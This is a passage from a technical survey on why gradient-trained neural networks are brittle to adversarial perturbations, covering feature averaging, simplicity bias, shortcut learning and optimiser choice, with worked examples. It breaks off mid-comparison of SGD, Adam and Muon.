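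A simplified dataset makes the difference easy to calculate. Each input has 10,000 numbers, and there are 16 clusters with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{16}$, each of length 100 and at right angles to all the others. The first eight clusters are positive and the other eight are negative. Every example sits exactly at its cluster's centre, which keeps the algebra short. Any two centres are 141.4 apart, so a boundary that separates the positive centres from the negative ones can be at most half that distance, 70.7, from the nearest centre.

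One accurate network has a single unit per class, whose weights are proportional to the average of that class's centres:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ u_+ \cdot x) - \max(0,\ u_- \cdot x), \qquad u_+ = \frac{\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_8}{10{,}000}, \quad u_- = \frac{\mu_9 + \dots + \mu_{16}}{10{,}000}$$

At $\mu_1$, the first unit outputs $100^2/10{,}000 = 1$ and the second outputs 0, so the score is 1. Now let an attacker subtract the positive centres and add the negative ones. The combined vector has length $\sqrt{16} \times 100 = 400$, so a perturbation of length $r$ uses $r/400$ of each centre. The first unit falls to $1 - 8r/400$, the second rises to $8r/400$, and the score becomes

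$$f = 1 - \frac{16\,r}{400} = 1 - \frac{r}{25}$$

The network's prediction flips once the perturbation is longer than 25. The same perturbation flips the prediction at all eight positive centres, and its reverse does so at all eight negative ones.

A more robust network has one unit per cluster, with a threshold:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{16} y_j \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\frac{\mu_j \cdot x}{10{,}000} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)\right)$$

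Its score at $\mu_1$ is also 1. Small steps towards many negative centres at once no longer lower the score, because each stays below its unit's threshold. The attacker's shortest route is to move halfway from $\mu_1$ to a single negative centre, which removes half of $\mu_1$ and adds half of the other centre. This takes a perturbation of length $100\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 70.7$, the best that any classifier could achieve.

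The table compares these two networks with a third that has one unit per cluster but no thresholds. All three give every cluster centre a score of exactly 1 for its own class. The middle column gives the quantity that the parameter-space margin problem minimises, after balancing each network's two layers to make that quantity as small as possible without changing the function the network computes.

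| Network | Half the sum of squared weights | Length of perturbation that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One averaging unit per class | 0.057 | 25 |
| One unit per cluster, no threshold | 0.16 | 33.3 |
| One unit per cluster, threshold of a quarter | 5.3 | 70.7 |

The network with the smallest weights is the easiest to fool. The thresholds account for most of the third network's weight total because the inputs are long compared with the bias terms. Scaling the inputs to length 1 would make the thresholds add less to that total, but the averaging network's total would still be only about a quarter of the third network's.

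For $k$ clusters split into equal halves, a perturbation of length $100/\sqrt{k}$ flips the averaging network, while the thresholded one still flips at 70.7, which is $\sqrt{k/2}$ times as large. At 16 clusters this ratio is about 2.8, and the averaging network flips at 25, a quarter of the input's length, which would be easy to see in an image. At 1,000 clusters the ratio is about 22, and a perturbation of about 3.2% of the input's length is enough to flip the averaging network.

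The widest-margin linear classifier on this dataset also has a margin of 25. A ReLU network could have a wider margin, but the averaging network's hidden units give it no wider a margin than the linear classifier's.

The KKT conditions also rule out the thresholded network directly. Suppose a positive unit is active only on cluster 1. Under the conditions, its weights are $c\mu_1$ and its bias is $c$, for some positive number $c$. Since $\mu_2$ is at right angles to $\mu_1$, the unit's input at $\mu_2$ is $c \times 0 + c = c$, which is positive. The unit is therefore active on cluster 2 as well, contrary to the assumption. A unit that responds to only one cluster needs a negative bias, which the conditions do not allow here.

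### What gradient flow provably does on clustered data

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues in the first section uses this kind of reasoning. Under its assumptions, every KKT point is non-robust, whatever the network's width or starting weights. Subtracting a single perturbation from the positive training examples and adding it to the negative ones flips the network's prediction on all of them. The perturbation depends only on the training set, so it changes the predictions of any two-layer network that gradient flow might reach on that data.

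The main version of the theorem limits the number of training examples to

$$\frac{d + 1}{3(M + 1)}$$

where $d$ is the input dimension and $M$ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different training inputs. With $d = 10{,}000$ and inputs exactly at right angles, that allows 3,333 examples. Real datasets often have more examples than input dimensions. In experiments, though, the same small perturbation also changed the labels of almost all the examples in much larger datasets, and its size did not depend on the network's width.

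Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the limit of roughly one example per dimension and extended the result from training examples to new ones. They assume the following:

1. The data form $k$ clusters, each with a single label. Examples scatter around each centre with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ below 1 in each input number.
2. The centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly at right angles. The more clusters there are, the closer to right angles they must be.
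3. The training set has at least $k \ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster. Its size must also stay below a limit that grows faster than any power of $d$.
4. The network is a two-layer ReLU network of any width, and gradient flow trains both layers.
5. At some point the average training loss falls below $1/n$.

These assumptions imply that, with high probability over the training set, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. If each class also has at least a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the answer on nearly every new example. This perturbation has the same direction as in the stylised example, and it works on every network that gradient flow might reach from any initialisation. Attackers of real networks have likewise found universal perturbations, which fool one network on many inputs, and transferable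 ones, which fool many different networks.

Finally, they construct a network that is also almost perfectly accurate on new examples, but flipping its answer takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$. Unlike the near-lookup table in the proof by Vardi and colleagues, this network needs only one thresholded unit per cluster. If the clusters are narrow enough, a simple learner that labels each input by its nearest example in the same training data is just as accurate, and flipping its answer takes a perturbation comparable to $\sqrt{d}$.

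Frei and colleagues show that, at any KKT point, all the clusters contribute to the hidden units by amounts of the same order, which explains both the accuracy and the brittleness. A new example is close to its own cluster's centre and nearly orthogonal to the other centres, so its own cluster's contribution determines the network's answer and makes it correct. But because every cluster contributes, the score also changes when the input moves along any of the $k$ centres, and an attacker can move the input along all of them at once.

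For the stylised example's 10,000 dimensions and 16 clusters, with an allowed failure probability of 1%, the assumptions permit anywhere from about 1,360 to about 54 million training examples. They are stricter about cluster width, because $\sigma$ can be at most about 0.017, so a typical example must lie within about 1.7 of a centre that is 100 from the origin. Larger dimensions allow wider clusters. The guarantee for the robust network is also conservative, since it covers perturbations only up to $\sqrt{d}/8 = 12.5$, and flipping even the averaging network takes a perturbation of 25. The general bounds show a gap between the two networks only when there are many clusters.

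### Feature averaging and finer labels

The KKT theorems describe where training ends after unlimited time, and they do not say exactly which network it reaches. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, answered both questions for ordinary gradient descent on a similar dataset. After a finite number of steps, each positive unit's weights are close to

$$\lambda \sum_{j\ \text{positive}} \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2}$$

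for some $\lambda > 0$, and each negative unit's weights are close to the same kind of sum over the negative centres. This is the averaging network of the example. It is almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs, and its accuracy falls almost to zero under perturbations of a length comparable to $\sqrt{d/k}$.

The proof requires small starting weights, a fixed second layer, and an input dimension on the order of $k^{10}$ or more. For 16 clusters, $k^{10}$ is about $10^{12}$, so the stylised example is far outside the theorem's range. The dimension requirement probably comes from the method of proof, because Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with 10 clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

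The outcome changes if each training example is labelled with its cluster and the network learns to predict which of the $k$ clusters an input belongs to. The predicted probabilities are then summed separately over the positive clusters and the negative clusters to give a two-class answer. Li and colleagues proved that, with this training, each unit aligns with a single cluster centre and the two-class answer withstands perturbations comparable to $\sqrt{d}$. In the stylised example, once the scores are large, the network in effect assigns each input to the nearest centre, so its answer flips only when the perturbation reaches a length of about 70.7.

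A network can predict the finer cluster labels almost perfectly and still not be robust. Li and colleagues describe one that gives each cluster's unit the weights of its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. In the stylised example, a perturbation of size about 43 would flip its prediction. Gradient descent doesn't arrive at this network, so its implicit bias makes networks trained on cluster labels more robust, even though it makes networks trained on only two labels less robust.

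Li and colleagues tested the idea on real images by merging classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, and the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the other five. On these two-class tasks, networks trained with all ten labels were more accurate under attack than networks trained with two. This fits the theory, but finer labels also carry more information and could improve robustness for other reasons. If averaging is responsible, the perturbation needed to change a network's prediction should shrink roughly with the square root of the number of classes merged. Measuring this would be a more specific test.

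Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels, yet small perturbations still reduce their accuracy almost to zero. Feature averaging could explain this only if each class contained many further features that the network averages, such as different poses or parts of an object. Li and colleagues conjecture that something like this happens, but their theorem does not cover it.

### Changing the activation

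Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the hidden units instead. Their polynomial ReLU computes

$$\frac{\max(0,\ w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary ReLU. For larger $p$ and inputs of length 1, it equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so the unit responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to $w$.

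This changes what the units learn early in training. When the starting weights are very small, each unit first changes direction and only later grows. A positive unit turns towards a combination of the positive centres on which it is active, with each centre weighted by $\cos^{p-1}$ of its angle to the unit. Take a unit whose cosines with two centres are 0.6 and 0.3. With $p = 1$ the centres have equal weight, so the unit turns towards their average. With $p = 2$ the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the cosines, so the balance between the centres doesn't change. With $p = 3$ the ratio is 4 to 1, so the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

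The same crossover appears in the size of the weights. For centres of length 1, using a separate unit for each of eight clusters gives a total weight size of 8 by the measure in the table. Using one averaging unit for all eight gives $8^{p/2}$, which is about 2.8 for an ordinary ReLU ($p = 1$), 8 for $p = 2$ and 22.6 for $p = 3$. The network with polynomial units is still homogeneous, so small weights and robustness can go together when the architecture makes averaging require larger weights than separate units do.

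Min and Vidal calculated the critical perturbations for two networks, one with averaging units and one with a polynomial unit per cluster. For centres of length 1 and narrow clusters, the critical perturbation is $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the first network and, when $p \ge 2$, $\sqrt{2}/2$ for the second. Scaled to the stylised example, these are 25 and 70.7. In 2024, the claim that gradient flow reaches these two networks was still a conjecture, supported by a simulation with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues then proved the part of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks in their own setting. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) later proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples, for Gaussian clusters whose centres are exactly at right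 angles.

On real data, the benefit remains but the explanation is less certain. In the 2024 experiments, networks with larger $p$ were more robust when classifying MNIST digits as even or odd, and slightly more accurate on clean images. Under the theory, their units should have learned individual digits, but they did not. The hidden features varied in more directions than those of an ordinary ReLU network, and Min and Vidal suspect that this explains the robustness. The polynomial networks were also more robust at recognising the ten digits separately, although that task lacks the merged classes on which the theory depends.

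### When training heads for a robust solution but gets there slowly

Even where the best margin is the end point of training, a finite number of steps may leave the network well short of it. Soudry and colleagues found that linear classifiers approach the widest margin only logarithmically. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a very small non-linear network:

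$$f(x) = \max(0,\ w_1x + b_1) - \max(0,\ w_2x + b_2)$$

The training set has two inputs, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one, and the loss is exponential. The most robust boundary is at 0, which gives both inputs a margin of 1. Gradient flow and gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size both converge to this boundary once the loss is below 0.5. But from almost every start, the boundary's distance from 0 after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

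Late in training, the boundary lies at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}$$

The two biases eventually grow at the same rate, so their difference settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator keeps growing, but only like $\ln t$, because each update shrinks exponentially as the scores rise. Suppose the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is exactly $\ln t$. After 1,000 steps, the boundary is 0.072 from the centre. Since $\ln(t^2) = 2 \ln t$, halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, to a million. Halving it again takes a trillion.

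Training can make the margin worse before it improves. With the standard starting values, both biases are zero, so a network that starts with the correct signs has its boundary exactly at 0. Unequal starting weights then push the biases apart, which moves the boundary away from the centre. Of 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 learned to classify both inputs, and in about a tenth of those the numerator settled at 1 or more. To come within 0.01 of the best margin, such a run would need a denominator of about 100, which would take more than $10^{43}$ steps.

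Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the exact optimum. But a network whose boundary is 0.036 from the centre after a million steps already has more than 96% of the best margin. A shortfall of less than 4% would not explain why networks fail under imperceptible perturbations. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics could arise in part of one, but they have not proved this.

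Slow convergence also does less harm to accuracy than to worst-case robustness. Vardi's survey describes a proof that, long before a linear classifier's direction settles, its margin on most training examples is large enough for it to generalise well. The remaining examples, with smaller margins, barely affect average accuracy, but an attacker could exploit inputs like them.

### How far the two-layer results reach

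The theorem about KKT points applies to deep homogeneous networks, including convolutional ones. Vardi, Frei and their colleagues prove that networks at these points have small input margins, but only for two-layer networks and nearly orthogonal data. Networks with skip connections, such as the ResNets in most of the experiments described so far, are not homogeneous, though Frei and colleagues mention an extension of the KKT theorem to a broader "quasi-homogeneous" family.

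The condition on the training loss is also hard to meet. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average loss would have to fall below 0.00002. Training often stops earlier, and weight decay prevents the unlimited weight growth that the theorem requires. Li and colleagues' result does not need unlimited training, which suggests that averaging can begin early, but it does require very small starting weights.

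Averaging seems to depend less on the exact arrangement of the data. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) considers data in which inputs from the same class point in similar directions and inputs from different classes point in different directions. There too, the units of each class align with the single direction that gives that class the widest margin. For eight orthogonal centres of equal length, that direction is their average.

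In the setting these results cover, brittleness arises from the combination of gradient-based training, ordinary ReLU units and coarse labels. Gradient-based training alone is not sufficient, because it finds robust solutions when each cluster has its own label or the units have a polynomial activation. Similar averaging plausibly reduces the input margin in deep networks trained on photographs, but nobody has shown how much of their brittleness it explains. Margins can also be small for the simpler reason that a network relies on one feature that is easy to change and ignores others that would have been harder to reverse.

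## The preference for simple features

When several features in the data predict the label, networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the simplest one first, and sometimes they never learn the others. Researchers call this simplicity bias. This bias can help a network generalise when the true pattern is simple, but it can also make the network brittle, because its answers depend on very little of the input. How much the bias explains depends on what "simple" means, which researchers define in several ways.

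### Four meanings of "simple"

- **Few linear pieces.** Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from a feature. If positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five stripes, the boundary needs four.
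- **Low frequency.** The output changes slowly as the input changes. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, cite evidence that networks learn such functions before rapidly varying ones.
- **Low rank.** The output depends on only a few directions in the input. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use this definition.
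- **Short description.** Few bits are enough to specify the function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build their theory on this idea.

A rule can be simple by some of these measures and complex by others. One example is a rule that labels a number between 0 and 1,000 by whether its whole-number part is even or odd. One sentence describes the rule, and it depends on a single direction. But it divides the range into 1,000 stripes, so it is very complex by the first two measures.

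Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose a measure of simplicity, "effective degree", that is practical for large networks. They follow a network's output along a straight line between two data points, fit a polynomial to it, and average the degrees of the terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients. If a term of degree 1 has weight 0.8 and one of degree 5 has weight 0.2, the effective degree is 1.8. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in 27 different ways, effective degree predicted the gap between training and test accuracy better than sharpness did.

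### Learning one component at a time

The clearest account of why training favours some patterns comes from a two-layer linear network, which computes $W_2W_1x$. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves its training exactly for inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into separate components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. A component's singular value $s$ measures the strength of the link.

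Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights that carry one component through the first and second layers, and let $u = ab$ be the strength the network has learned so far. Under gradient flow on the squared error,

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, these combine into

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

Each layer's update is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so a component that starts small hardly grows at first. It then grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, and levels off at $u = s$. Starting from $u_0$, it reaches half its final strength at

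$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s - u_0}{u_0}$$

If $u_0 = 0.001$, a component with $s = 4$ reaches half its final strength at $1.04\tau$ and one with $s = 1$ at $3.45\tau$. The weaker component takes about 3.3 times as long. This ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink, because the time is then nearly proportional to $1/s$. The stronger component reaches 99% of its final strength at $1.61\tau$, when the weaker one has reached 2.4% of its own.

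This sequence depends on having two layers, but not on batch noise. In a one-layer linear model with the same inputs, every component reaches half strength at the same time, at about $0.69\tau$.

Learning strong components first helps if they reflect the true pattern and the weak ones come from accidents in the training set, such as wrong labels. Stopping training at $1.61\tau$ would keep nearly all of the pattern and very little of the noise. With enough hidden units and time, however, the network would also learn the noise. The same order of learning does harm if the strong component is a spurious feature and the weak one is the one the network needs in use.

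Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a non-linear network on one task, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), deep transformers, the networks behind most language models, typically learn interactions among few inputs before interactions among many. The optimiser may also change this order, a possibility that *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines.

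### When networks use one feature and ignore the rest

To test how far simplicity bias goes, Shah and colleagues built data in which they knew how simple each feature was. Each example had 50 features. The first was linear, with values from 0.1 to 1 for positive examples and from −1 to −0.1 for negative ones. The other 49 were "slab" features, whose values fell into five stripes with alternating labels. Any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. They rotated the data at random so that no input number corresponded to a single feature.

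A randomisation test can show which features a trained network uses. The test replaces one feature's value in each test example with the value from another, randomly chosen example, and leaves the other features and the label unchanged. In a task with two equally common classes, a network that relies entirely on that feature falls to 50% accuracy, because half the replacement values come from the wrong class. If the network doesn't use the feature, its accuracy doesn't change.

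Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, whereas randomising all 49 slab features at once left their accuracy unchanged and their scores essentially the same. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network given 249 slab features and one linear one. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the architecture nor a shortage of data had prevented the networks from learning them before. Relative simplicity also mattered, since networks given one five-stripe feature and many seven-stripe ones used only the five-stripe feature.

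The dynamics of linear networks may explain this preference. In the simplest slab feature, negative examples have the value 0, and positive ones have −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average is 0 in both classes, so the feature has no linear correlation with the label, and a linear network would never learn it. A ReLU network can learn it, but the linear feature may first reduce the loss so much that little gradient remains. Shah and colleagues proved that, after a limited number of mini-batch steps, a two-layer ReLU network gives the linear feature far more weight than the slab and has almost no error on new examples.

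Another version of the test used images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, classified the joined images perfectly, and swapping the photographs between examples had no effect. Swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to about chance. The photographs could also have been used to tell the classes apart, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

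Simplicity bias can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network relying on it alone could get at most 95% right. The data also contained seven-stripe features that allowed 100% accuracy. Networks still relied on the linear feature and reached only 94% to 95% on the test set, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have fitted many of the uninformative examples in ways that did not carry over to new data.

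### What ignoring features does to the margin

Suppose an input has 100 features, each equal to 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. If a network relies on only one feature, an attacker can change its answer by moving that feature from 1 to 0, a perturbation of length 1. If the network averages all 100, the attacker must bring the average to 0. The smallest perturbation that does this moves every feature by 1 and has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$. With $d$ features, relying on one instead of all of them reduces the margin from order $\sqrt{d}$ to order 1.

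Using every feature does not necessarily help if the limit on the attacker's changes applies to each input value separately, as in the usual image attack. In this example, both networks fail once the attacker can change each feature by up to 1.

Shah and colleagues also searched for universal perturbations. For a DenseNet-121 trained on the joined images, 99.3% of the perturbation's budget fell on the digit. Essentially the same perturbation fooled fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the slab data, which suggests another reason why attacks transfer between networks. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training made the networks use the complex features.

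### Spurious features and texture

The slab and digit experiments use artificial data, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that their conclusions extend to other datasets. To explain failures under distribution shift, they also hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. In their example, colour is enough to distinguish swans from bears other than polar bears, while shape works for all bears but requires a more complicated boundary.

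Texture is a likely example of such a feature. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape, and that making them rely more on shape improved accuracy and robustness. A network can recognise fur from a small patch, but it must relate distant parts of the image to recognise an outline. Texture is therefore plausibly simpler, although we don't know how many linear pieces either cue needs in a photograph.

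Morwani and colleagues found that networks classifying real photographs can similarly depend on few features. They used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet to convert each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small two-layer network on those numbers. On one dataset, Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the small network classified 91.9% of images correctly. When they kept only three directions of each image's representation and took the rest from another image, accuracy fell only to 91.5%, even though a separate network could classify the birds well from the remaining directions.

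Exchanging the other directions changed the network's scores by about 25%, so the network did not ignore them completely. The experiment does not establish whether the three directions mainly describe the background or the bird. It shows that networks can leave useful information in real images largely unused, but not that the features they use are spurious.

A preference for what is easy can do harm even without a spurious feature. Bell and Sagun combined an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a harder one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, using the same number of examples for each. A ResNet-18 trained on both eventually fitted all the training images, but the gap in test accuracy between the tasks was larger than when they trained a separate network on each.

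### Shortcuts that widen the margin

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a more reliable feature later. They argue that the preference for wide margins can favour a shortcut (an easily learned spurious feature) even when a stable feature predicts every label correctly.

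In one experiment, gradient descent trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each with 300 input numbers. One number was the label itself, 1 or −1. Another was a shortcut, 10 or −10, whose sign matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The rest were random noise. The classifier fitted the whole training set, but its test accuracy was below 40%.

A smaller case shows how this can happen. The shortcut gets 90 of 100 training examples right and 10 wrong. To keep the algebra short, we assume that each example also has its own noise number, which has size 17 in that example and is zero in all the others. As before, the widest-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 for its own class.

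1. Using only the stable feature takes a weight of 1, so the vector has length 1.
2. Using only the shortcut takes a weight of 0.1. This gives 90 examples a score of 1, but the other 10 get −1.
3. To raise each of those 10 examples to a score of 1, the classifier can put a weight of $2/17 \approx 0.118$ on that example's own noise number.
4. The whole vector then has length $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 10 \times 0.118^2} \approx 0.39$.

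Following the shortcut and memorising its exceptions therefore gives a much wider margin than using the stable feature. The widest-margin classifier uses the stable feature a little, but the shortcut has about six times as much influence on its scores. When the shortcut is wrong on a new example, the memorised noise does not help, and the classifier makes a mistake.

Puli and colleagues proved a general version for cases where the shortcut fails on few examples, has a large enough scale, and comes with enough noise dimensions. The result does not require more weights than training examples. It depends on the loss, which keeps falling as scores rise on examples the classifier already gets right. They therefore tried losses that push all the scores towards the same value, since the stable feature gives every example the same score, whereas the shortcut raises some scores and lowers others.

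On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% with the standard loss to between 75.9% and 80.5% with the new losses. On photographs of celebrities, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the standard loss's results on the celebrity photographs varied widely. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay also improved the standard loss's result on those photographs by more than 20 points. The gains support the view that the objective contributes to shortcut learning, but they do not show that margins are the whole cause.

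Whether this explanation competes with simplicity bias depends on the definition of "simple". Both features in the linear example need one piece, so the number of pieces cannot explain why gradient descent favours the shortcut. But the shortcut's average product with the label is $10 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 8$, compared with 1 for the stable feature, and gradient descent learns this stronger signal sooner.

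In one setting, the margin preference itself produces simplicity bias. Morwani and colleagues studied infinitely wide two-layer networks on data where one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary and the others need curved or broken ones. They proved that, under some technical conditions, if gradient flow converges, the network ends up using only the linear feature, so the bias can persist to the end of training. The theorem applies only when the linear feature separates the classes by a gap of at least 2 and no other feature's gap exceeds 1.

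### How more data can change the choice

A simple shortcut may stop being attractive as the training set grows. Marty and colleagues compare learning with sending the training labels to somebody who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels and then correct its errors. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected number of bits is, apart from a constant that is the same for every rule,

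$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description, which is small for a simple rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule is imperfect. The account depends on the assumption that networks learn the rule with the lowest total.

Three rules could each recognise an animal in a photograph. One uses the background, one uses the animal's body, and one also uses subtle cues about where the photograph was taken, because some animals are more common in some places. The table gives each rule's total for invented values of $L$ and $D$, with the lowest total for each training-set size in bold.

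| Rule | $L$ | $D$ | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Body | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | **3,000** | 201,000 |
| Body and location | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,100 | 11,000 | **110,000** |

The body rule starts to give the shortest total description at 3,000 examples, where the 900 extra bits needed to describe it equal the saving of 0.3 bits per label. The location rule overtakes it at 90,000. More data therefore moves the network away from the shortcut at first, but later towards cues that may fail in a new place. More varied training data can make the first change happen with fewer examples, because it makes the background less reliable.

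Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits whose colour was a simple spurious feature. Each image also had a watermark from a set specific to its source, and a network could exploit the watermarks only by memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on digit shape in one set of experiments, and from digit shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks shifted gradually instead of all at once.

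The close match is partly due to how the researchers measured simplicity. They estimated $L$ by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the extra loss before the networks learned it. The theory can therefore predict which feature a network will use from how quickly the network learns each one separately, but doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

The noisy slab experiment would be a good further test. The linear rule needs about one extra bit for each of the uninformative 10% of examples, or about 4,000 bits across the 40,000 training examples. If describing a seven-stripe rule takes less than 4,000 bits more than describing the linear one, the theory predicts that the networks would already have switched. Otherwise, they should switch with more data.

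### Why adversarial perturbations can look complex

If networks have a simplicity bias, an attack should target simple cues, as it did on the joined images. But on ordinary photographs, many adversarial perturbations look like faint static, which does not seem simple.

The different meanings of "simple" partly resolve this. In the earlier attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the assumed score had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each of 3,072 numbers. That score is linear and depends on one direction, so it is as simple as possible in number of pieces and in rank. But if the signs follow no pattern, describing them takes 3,072 bits, and the perturbation that exploits them looks like random noise. A complex-looking perturbation is therefore compatible with a preference for few pieces or low rank, but it contradicts the idea that networks use only features that have short descriptions or look simple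 to people.

However, compatibility is weak evidence that simplicity bias causes this brittleness. To show that it does, researchers would need to find more robust features in the same photographs and show that networks neglect them because they are more complex. Networks may also use non-robust features only because these features predict the label well, whether or not they are simple.

### How much the architecture contributes

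Architecture may favour simple functions before training begins. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises arguments that the mapping from weights to functions is biased, so that random weights tend to produce simple functions. It also mentions networks with special activations that favour complex functions, so not all architectures share this bias. The guess-and-check experiments fit this view, since the networks found this way did much better than chance on new images.

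How easy a feature is to learn also varies between architectures. Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of image classes by how well different models told them apart, and the rankings only partly matched. The distance between classes in the raw images explained almost none of the differences in difficulty.

But architecture alone does not explain why the networks in the slab experiments ignored 49 useful features, because the same architectures learned slabs when the linear feature was absent. Shah and colleagues also trained a network to rely on slabs, mixed its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When at least half of the mixture was random, the network came to rely only on the linear feature. Even when they kept all of the slab-trained weights, the network began to use the linear feature as well.

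## What changes when SGD is replaced by Adam or Muon

If SGD's own bias makes networks accurate in some ways and brittle in others, training the same architecture on the same data with a different optimiser should change that pattern. Experiments with Adam and Muon show that it does, though neither produces networks that are more robust in general than those trained with SGD. Both can give more influence to features with weak gradients, which helps when a strong feature is misleading but hurts when a weak one is. The experiments give no evidence that changing the optimiser alone protects a network against worst-case perturbations.

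### How the three updates treat weak directions

Let $W_t$ be one weight matrix after $t$ steps, and let $G_t$ be the gradient of the batch loss with respect to it. SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t$$

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its squared entries, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,G_t, \qquad Q_t = \beta_2 Q_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,G_t^2, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat Q_t} + \epsilon}$$

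The squares, the root and the division apply to each entry separately. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the first step, $\hat M$ is the gradient and $\hat Q$ is its square, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by almost exactly $\eta$. Theorists often study signGD, a simplified Adam that does this at every step.

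Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix $M_t$ can be written as $U_t\Sigma_tV_t^\top$, where $U_t$ and $V_t$ contain orthogonal directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_t$ contains their sizes, called singular values. Muon decomposes its running average of the gradient in this way and drops the sizes:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_tV_t^\top$$

Computing the decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates $U_tV_t^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications. Theorists use a simplified Muon with an exact decomposition and no running average.

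Suppose the gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

It has a singular value of 10 along the direction $(1, 1)$ and 1 along $(1, -1)$. The table gives the first step of each method, in multiples of $\eta$.

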